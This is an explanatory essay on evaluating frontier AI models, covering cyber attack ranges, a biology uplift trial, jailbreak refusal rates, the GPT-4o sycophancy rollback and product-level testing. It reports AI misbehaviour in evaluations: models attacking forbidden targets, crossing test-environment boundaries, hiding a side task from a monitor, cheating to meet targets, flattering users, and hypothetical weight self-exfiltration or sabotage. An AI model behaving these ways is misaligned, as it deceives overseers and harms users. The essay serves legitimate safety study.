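AISI's cyber ranges are threat simulations. One, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

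Those three successes in ten attempts show that the model can finish the range, but not how reliably. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so AISI expected better results with a larger token budget.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

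The rise from three to six could be due to chance. Two versions with the same true success rate of 45 per cent would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first completion of Cooling Tower strengthens the case for a real improvement. Either way, a verdict on one version of a model may not hold for the next, even when both have the same name.

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the ranges had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. On a real network, an alarm during the first of ten attempts might prevent the rest.

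Some sceptics think that claims about these models are exaggerated. One of their arguments, reported by the research organisation Epoch AI in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, is that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. AISI's results partly support the comparison, because GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. But the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can't enable one. Safeguards may have stopped attackers, defenders may have kept up, or few people may have tried.

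AISI also compares models with human experts by estimating a time horizon, the length of task (in expert working time) that a model completes with a given reliability. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The human times are rough because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

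These tasks are now largely too easy for the newer models. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, even under the low token limit. When a model gets nearly everything right, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability. AISI is now building ranges with active defences.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A model can attack a simulated network by itself, but in many biological scenarios a person has to do the work by hand, so evaluators need an uplift study for those. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this kind.

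The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they made was a standard research tool. The LLM group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

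The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the LLM group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) succeeded. The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out either that LLMs made success much less likely or that they made it more than twice as likely.

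When Hong and colleagues saw how few people had finished, they decided to run a second analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that LLM access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42. Given the statistical model and its assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval), and about an 85 per cent probability that LLMs help at all. The best guess is a modest benefit, but a small disadvantage is also possible. This analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

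The trial was also much less sensitive than the researchers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent with the internet and 40 per cent with LLMs. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that there was no difference.

Other results suggest the models did help somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the LLM group than of the internet group reached the step. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture than people who used them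 less.

LLMs helped beginners very little, even though they had already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that this was because novices couldn't tell when an answer was wrong and didn't know what to ask next. Four in ten participants in the LLM group never showed a model a picture of their work. CSET describes an earlier study of attack planning in which differences in the participants' expertise mattered more than access to a model.

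This clumsy use of the models is a flaw in the trial only under some threat models. It is realistic for a lone beginner with a few hours of training in LLMs, but the trial probably understates the help available to a group that spends months learning to get the most out of a model. The trial may also overstate what a beginner could achieve outside the laboratory, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

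The trial's timing also limits its use. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks, and the researchers added both to the trial. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers were already testing later models. A developer that has to decide within weeks whether to release a model can't wait for a new trial, so it has to infer the model's effect from faster tests and older trials.

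### Safeguards and the model's own behaviour

If a model may be dangerous without safeguards, the developer has to find out how well the safeguards work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a single model released in two forms in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra protections in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer, and Anthropic offers it only through restricted programmes. One set of tests can measure the underlying ability of both forms, but each set of protections needs its own evaluation.

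OpenAI tested the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. But an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again. If each version had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, ten versions would give the attacker a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests are harder to get past the model than others, but the calculation shows why a developer wouldn't rely on refusals alone. OpenAI also uses classifiers that look for misuse across the system and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers high-risk.

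Stronger safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI had warned that Astra's protections could interrupt harmless work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

These protections are mainly aimed at malicious users. A highly capable model might also do harm without being asked to, so developers run propensity evaluations, which place it in situations that tempt it to misbehave. OpenAI gave Astra very hard or impossible cyber tasks, with tempting targets nearby that it wasn't supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. In a different evaluation, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to cross the boundaries of its test environment in 1.5 per cent of cases. Anthropic rated all of these cases low in severity.

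Finding no bad behaviour has the same weaknesses as evidence as a model's failure on a dangerous task, and it applies only to the situations the evaluators thought of. Anthropic therefore also tests whether a model could hide a harmful side task from an automated monitor. Opus 5.5 almost never managed this when the monitor could read its reasoning, but on one test it succeeded 49 per cent of the time when the monitor could not. Anthropic's monitors can read the reasoning in practice, so the results are reassuring only as long as that remains true.

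### Two decisions in September 2026

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it gathered more evidence and strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

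The main evidence was Astra's performance in tests. It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

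A working exploit is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the test, but OpenAI still had to use its judgement. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and people could reasonably disagree about how many successes that requires. OpenAI's wider conclusion, that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, is harder to check because it depends on how well tests against known kinds of attack predict what new attackers will do.

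OpenAI released the model on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026) but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The evaluation continued after the release. According to the system card's list of changes (OpenAI, 2026), by 22 September OpenAI had updated some alignment evaluations (tests of whether the model behaves as intended) and added Astra's results on the updated tests.

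Anthropic made a different kind of decision about Claude Opus 5.5 the same month. It treats the model as having reached CB-1 but does not claim to have proved it. Anthropic had written of Mythos 5.1 that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. Opus 5.5 was about as capable in this area as earlier models that Anthropic had treated as CB-1, so Anthropic gave it the same treatment, including real-time filters.

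For CB-2, Anthropic had to justify its conclusion that Opus 5.5 could not take the place of rare specialists. It reported that the model performed much like Mythos 5.1, which it had already placed below the threshold, and that experts who tested Opus 5.5 found the same weaknesses. The model struggled to come up with original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice.

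*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, agrees that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. The verdict relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with more. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its conclusions on chemical and biological risk, although it had done so for some other risks. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1, so any mistake about the older model could carry over to the newer one.

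A numerical cut-off wouldn't remove the need for judgement. For a separate threshold on automating AI research, Anthropic uses a test based on engineering problems that its own staff have solved. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its researchers would score 85 per cent. Opus 5.5 scored far lower, at 55.8 per cent. According to a reader's notes on an earlier system card, *Section 2*, the company's policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds since February 2026 and more on an overall assessment of risk.

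Anthropic chose its safeguards in the same way. It placed both Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 below CB-2, but gave Opus 5.5 broader protections that also restrict some biology research with legitimate uses. It gave the narrower set to Sonnet 5.5, which it judged to be well behind Opus 5.5 in this area.

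## Can good product results stand in for a frontier safety evaluation?

The evidence behind the Astra and Opus 5.5 decisions came largely from tests designed to bring out dangerous abilities. These tests are slow and expensive, so a developer might hope to avoid them. Suppose its current model runs in thousands of products, customers like it, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to it. The developer proposes to release its next model with only ordinary product evals and a cautious rollout. Good product results can replace a frontier safety evaluation only if they would justify the release by themselves.

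### The case for learning from release

OpenAI has long defended learning through gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company took a different approach when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now describes that approach as outsized caution relative to a system's apparent power. OpenAI expects progress to be continuous, so it believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In an earlier statement, it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

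Experience gives this view some support. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, and two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and restored limited access.

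Real use also provides more direct evidence than the proxies frontier safety evaluators rely on, because it reveals harms that have actually happened to customers. And millions of users will try things that no test designer thought of.

All this is a good reason to learn from release, but OpenAI doesn't claim it makes testing unnecessary. In the same earlier statement, OpenAI says powerful systems should undergo rigorous safety evaluations. A developer that replaces those evaluations with a product record also has to assume that its next model will be similar enough to the last one for the record to apply.

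Fortune (2025) reported doubts about that assumption. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from their predecessors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, warned that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully dealt with them. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its record on GPT-2.

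### Ordinary requests and hidden abilities

Product results are weak evidence about severe danger, because a model that can write working exploits may handle refunds just as well as a model that can't. By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis only if its probability depends on whether the hypothesis is true. If the shop's agent would pass 94 per cent of its tests whether or not the underlying model could help someone build a weapon, the score doesn't change the odds that the model is dangerous. A good score might even raise those odds slightly, because more capable models tend to be better at both product tasks and dangerous ones.

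Dangerous abilities mostly appear when someone looks for them, so frontier safety evaluators put a lot of work into elicitation. OpenAI learned that Astra could break through the defences of a well-protected browser by having experts give it that task. The shop could read refund conversations for years without learning this.

A general product such as ChatGPT is a harder case, because some of its users are attackers. Its records contain evidence about misuse, as OpenAI's early experience showed. But an attacker can split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, and even a complete log of the model's advice doesn't show whether it worked in a laboratory or on somebody's network. The records also cover only the model with its safeguards on, so months without apparent misuse are little evidence of what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

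### What a run of clean results can rule out

Even if product conversations were perfectly relevant, there would have to be an enormous number of them to rule out a rare disaster. Suppose a model fails dangerously with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

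(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a test produces no failures in n trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 500 trials therefore still allows a failure rate as high as 0.6 per cent. The approximation is rougher for short runs. For ten trials without a failure it gives 30 per cent, while the exact bound is 26 per cent.

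A tiny rate can still mean many failures in a popular product. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation, the bounds would work out like this:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 500 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 150,000 |
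| 1 million | 0.0003% | 1,500 |
| 30 million | 0.00001%, or one in ten million | 50 |

A shop with 1,000 conversations a day would need 82 years to collect 30 million of them. OpenAI could collect them very quickly, which would give live products an advantage over any test suite if every conversation gave the failure a chance to happen. But if only one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, 30 million conversations contain about 30 relevant trials. Even if the model fails in none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate in such attempts is about 10 per cent.

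The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If a monitor catches only one failure in ten, the developer needs ten times as many clean conversations for the same bound. A monitor can perform far worse, as the coffee brand's quality gate did. Live conversations take place after release, so a developer that relies on them will discover a catastrophic failure only after it happens.

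Frontier safety evaluators can't run 30 million trials either. They concentrate on situations where failure is most likely, so that a few hundred trials can be informative. This is necessary even when a developer has a great deal of product data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replay past conversations with an unreleased model. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is just under 10 per cent), and they recommend investing in other methods for such risks.

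*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) partly gets around the sampling limit by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful output, even if the model refuses on most attempts. A single trial will almost always fail to distinguish a prompt that works once in 10,000 attempts from a harmless one, but their probabilities differ. The paper converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the paper fits a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it to a much larger number of prompts.

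They tested the method on automatically written prompts for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. When forecasting the risk from the single riskiest prompt, the method underestimated it in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

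Forecasting rare failures makes a small safety test more informative, but it doesn't turn a product eval into a safety test. The prompts in the misuse experiments already asked for something dangerous. A forecast based on a shop's refund requests would only predict rare failures on refund requests. The forecasts also assume that later prompts will come from the same source, which isn't true of an attacker who learns from each refusal.

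### Danger before public release

A model can do harm before it has any customers. The main statement of this argument is *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR accepts that testing before release makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but merely possessing a powerful model can put outsiders at risk. Someone may steal the weights, an employee may secretly misuse the model, or an AI agent working inside the company may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers.

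Theft is especially hard to undo. A developer can end the risks from public or staff use of a model by stopping that use. But once the model has been trained, its weights can be stolen even if nobody uses it again.

A few months later, Apollo Research, which also evaluates frontier models, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The paper calls the governance of advanced systems inside AI companies a "critical blind spot" and predicts that companies will first use the most advanced future systems internally. If so, some of the greatest risks will arise while the public product record still describes an older model.

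METR's argument also counts against a frontier safety evaluation run the week before launch, and METR itself criticises leading developers' safety policies for focusing on that moment. It considers pre-deployment testing probably necessary, since it can prevent harms such as cybercrime by outside users, but insufficient. It wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at least before widespread internal use. It also wants them to improve their security and forecast what future models will be able to do.

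A defender of gradual release could reply that a company's own staff are its first users, so internal use is an early stage of the rollout. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model fits this reply quite well. The company limited access, paused when it noticed the failures, and said the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment. But the episode also supports METR's position, because the unwanted behaviour occurred before any public release. Internal use worked as a test because the company could see the failures and stop them in time. It can't serve as a test for theft, because the developer may have no control over any failures after the first.

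Even if preventing theft is the security team's job, a developer has to decide how much protection the model's weights need, and when. That depends on what a thief could do with them, which a dangerous-capability evaluation can help estimate but a customer-satisfaction score can't.

### Do more capable models get better safety scores?

The developer could still defend its proposal statistically. If models that did better at ordinary work were also reliably safer, it could infer safety from product results without testing for safety directly. Research on benchmarks gives a rough check on whether the two go together, although benchmark scores are only a proxy for results in a particular product.

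An early large study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one measure of general capability. It then correlated the models' ranking on that measure with their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship.

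| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
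| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues argued that the benchmarks with the high figures at the top mostly measure ability, and that a company could present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". More capable models did worse on some benchmarks, all of which tested behaviour. Evidently, a model can know that an action is wrong and still take it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, also reports that in several of them agents recognised an action as unsafe and went ahead anyway.

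The models in that study are now old. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of the developer's proposal. Across 20 models from 2024 and 2025, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with performance on retail customer-service tasks much like the online shop's. In fictional scenarios that gave models an opportunity to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Resistance to jailbreaks had almost no relationship with knowledge (0.08).

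The negative correlation for blackmail and leaks shrank to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues enlarged the group to 40 models, and they treat all their analyses as exploratory. The result is too fragile to show that knowledge makes models more dangerous in this way. But the developer needs a strong and stable positive correlation, and there is no sign of one.

Wang and colleagues also found a problem with one of the safety scores. AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, gives a model credit for safety if it tries and fails. Of the 18 models that completed three of the safety benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest on AgentHarm. It is a small model with the second-lowest score on graduate-level science questions, so its good result may be partly due to incompetence. A more capable model of the same type could complete more of the harmful tasks, and score as less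 safe, without being more willing to help.

User approval is also a poor guide to safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) compares models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) with their tendency to choose harmful actions as agents. The correlation between rating and safety was only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the models most prone to choosing harmful actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less prone than most.

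Among the newest models, the more capable ones still don't seem to be reliably safer. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) evaluates 15 of them on human rights in everyday life. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score by a wide margin, yet it was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability.

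*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) offers an explanation for such mixed results. It pressures agents to meet a performance target and compares smaller and larger models from the same family. Sometimes the larger model was better at finding a way to cheat. In other cases it was better at working out who the shortcut would harm, so it refused and admitted that it had missed the target. Whether greater ability leads to cheating or refusal depends on what most influences the model's plan.

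Treating safety as one quantity that a product score might predict is also a problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often ranked models differently. For example, two bias benchmarks had opposite relationships with reasoning ability. Accuracy on BBQ rose with reasoning ability, because a model can get the ambiguous questions wrong by reasoning badly. Scores on DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks a model to guess people's incomes from their personal details, fell as reasoning ability rose. This may be because models that know more about real inequality make guesses that differ more between groups. Desai and colleagues found similar patterns in models from before and after October 2024.

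Dangerous capabilities, unlike behaviour, increase fairly dependably with general ability. Models that are better at ordinary software work, for example, tend to be better at finding flaws to exploit. Weak general performance is therefore some evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic made this kind of inference about Haiku 5.5. Excellent product results don't support that inference, and they are a reason to test more carefully.

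### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a company relies on good product results. The new version, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

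OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

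OpenAI had four kinds of review before a release:

- Offline evaluations tested mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness on fixed sets of prompts.
- In spot checks, which OpenAI called "vibe checks", experienced staff used the model and judged how it behaved.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch and mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. For potential frontier models, they included checks for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model fail).
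- A/B tests with a small number of users compared ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the model based on the favourable test results, despite the testers' unease.

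By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its review process and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to spot checks, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about LLMs, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evals and A/B tests over the testers (*Expanding on what we missed with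 sycophancy*).

User approval was an especially poor safeguard here because thumbs-up ratings helped shape the update and were also among the measures in the A/B test that informed its release. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, even if it has become worse for its users.

A frontier safety evaluation probably wouldn't have caught the problem either. A model that is useless for building weapons can still tell an angry user that they are right about everything. The frontier-risk checks tested for severe harms, and the other blocking tests were mostly designed around malicious users, whereas this update put ordinary users who wanted advice at risk.

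Gradual release exposed the fault within days, as its defenders would expect, and OpenAI could reverse the update because it still controlled the model. It couldn't have recalled stolen weights or an exploit that attackers had already used. OpenAI draws a similar distinction and says it relies on extensive testing before launch for known frontier risks, and on real use to help it spot subtler problems, such as a change in tone.

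## Can a frontier safety evaluation stand in for testing the product?

The developer's evaluation of a frontier model can replace the online shop's own only if it would justify letting the refund agent serve customers. The shop might be tempted by the opposite shortcut, skipping its own evaluation, because the developer has spent months testing the model the shop pays to use, and the model comes with a long and mostly reassuring system card. The shop's engineers would otherwise spend weeks reading transcripts and checking an LLM judge.

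### What a builder inherits

A builder can rely on some of the model developer's work. It has no reason to run its own laboratory trial of whether the model helps novices make a virus, and would probably run one badly. It also benefits from the developer's refusal training and general quality tests, as long as nothing in the application undoes those benefits.

Husain accepts part of this argument. In *How to Master AI Evals*, the podcast host Aakash asked him whether teams need evals at all. Husain said that everyone does, but that some can be less rigorous because somebody else may have done the testing upstream. For example, developers of the models behind coding agents test them extensively on code, so a team might manage to build a simple coding product by using it constantly and fixing whatever annoys them.

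Husain doesn't extend this to most other products. He went on to discuss Nurture Boss, an assistant that answers prospective tenants for apartment managers. It offered a customer in California a virtual tour of an apartment in Texas and confirmed the booking when the customer accepted. But the building didn't offer virtual tours, so the booking tool had scheduled an in-person visit. When the customer asked to move the tour by a day, the assistant made a second booking without cancelling the first. Testing the model alone could not have found either fault, because both depend on what the booking tool can do.

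People who think evals are unnecessary often cite Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. LangWatch, which sells evaluation software, says in *Are evals dead?* that the main example in the dispute was the claim that Claude Code and many other coding agents have no evals. That was roughly true of Claude Code at first. Anthropic says it began by iterating quickly on feedback from employees and outside users. Anthropic later added evals, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, and then for more complex behaviour such as over-engineering.

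Feedback from staff is still valuable. Willison noted in July 2026 that new Claude Code features go to Anthropic's employees first, and that the team ships only the ones those employees keep using. This works unusually well for a coding agent because the people who build it are also typical users and can often tell within minutes that the code doesn't run. The shop's engineers don't regularly return shoes, so one who tries the agent at lunch may never notice that it has falsely promised a refund. Even a customer who receives that promise may not notice for a week.

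### When the model is fine and the product isn't

Claude Code also provides some of the best evidence against relying on upstream tests. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default setting made the model reason less before answering. Anthropic had wanted to shorten delays so long that the screen seemed frozen.
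- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have cleared the model's older reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Together with other prompt changes, it reduced the quality of the code.

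The API, through which other companies use the same models, was unaffected. A new frontier safety evaluation would have found nothing wrong, since the faults were in the settings, code and instructions around the model. If the company that trained the model can damage its own product this way, a shop that knows much less about the model can too.

The case also shows the limits of product evals. At first, neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its evals reproduced the problems. The team had tested the length limit internally for several weeks, and the evals it ran showed no drop. Later, the team removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, and one eval showed a drop of 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. For the reasoning setting, the evals had correctly shown slightly worse results and much shorter delays, but Anthropic misjudged which mattered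 more to its users.

Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evals on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. A prompt that suits one model can be wrong for the next. According to Willison's notes, lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' results worse, and Claude Code's system prompt had recently shrunk by 80 per cent. A shop that switches to a better model but keeps its old prompt therefore can't assume the agent will improve.

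### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They object to the assumption that a model is safe or unsafe in itself, which they think is so common in AI that people rarely state it. They argue that asking whether something is safe makes sense only in a specified context. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes their comparison of a model that nobody can misuse with a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

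A request to write a polite email about an unpaid invoice shows what they mean. A shop's accounts department might send the email to a customer who owes money, or a fraudster might send it to thousands of strangers with a link to a fake payment page. The text can be identical in both cases, and the model's input includes neither the recipients nor the page. Training the model to be more careful wouldn't supply that information, and an attacker can leave out anything that would reveal the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers can't leave questions of safety to the model, especially questions of misuse.

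Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment context. Deciding where to put each one takes skill, and a blanket rule against either level doesn't help.

Detailed help with a biological weapon is probably the example that best supports Cullen. Such help is acceptable in very few contexts, so the model needs much less information to refuse correctly than it does for the invoice. A safeguard in the model also covers every product built on it, including those whose builders never thought about weapons. And if a model lacks a dangerous ability, it still lacks it when someone steals the weights and runs them without filters, at least until the thief trains it further. A frontier safety evaluation can therefore establish something useful about a model before anyone knows which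 products will use it.

The shop still needs to run its tests. Even a model with perfect values can't determine from a chat whether a parcel arrived, whether the person typing owns the account, or whether the returns policy changed on Monday. Cullen's position implies testing at both levels, because a safeguard in the application needs to be tested there.

### What companies in Singapore wanted to test

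The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), tried to find out what companies need from such tests. In February 2025 it launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed LLM applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the participants came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including the UK, the US and Taiwan. Sixteen of the applications were live, seven of them in a trial version or with a limited group of users.

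Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. The most common was inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent output, chosen for 15 of the 17 applications. Breaking rules specific to the use and producing unsafe content were chosen for nine each. Reputational damage and unfair bias were chosen for five each, security and improper disclosure of data for three each, and a lack of transparency towards users for one. No deployer chose weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over AI.

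A model developer could have tested little of this in advance. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, worried about offending local religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. MIND Interview screens job candidates, so its testers compared outcomes by sex, by race and by the two combined. Changi Airport's testers measured false refusals, the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. A developer might count a cautious refusal as a success, but it doesn't help a traveller looking for a lounge.

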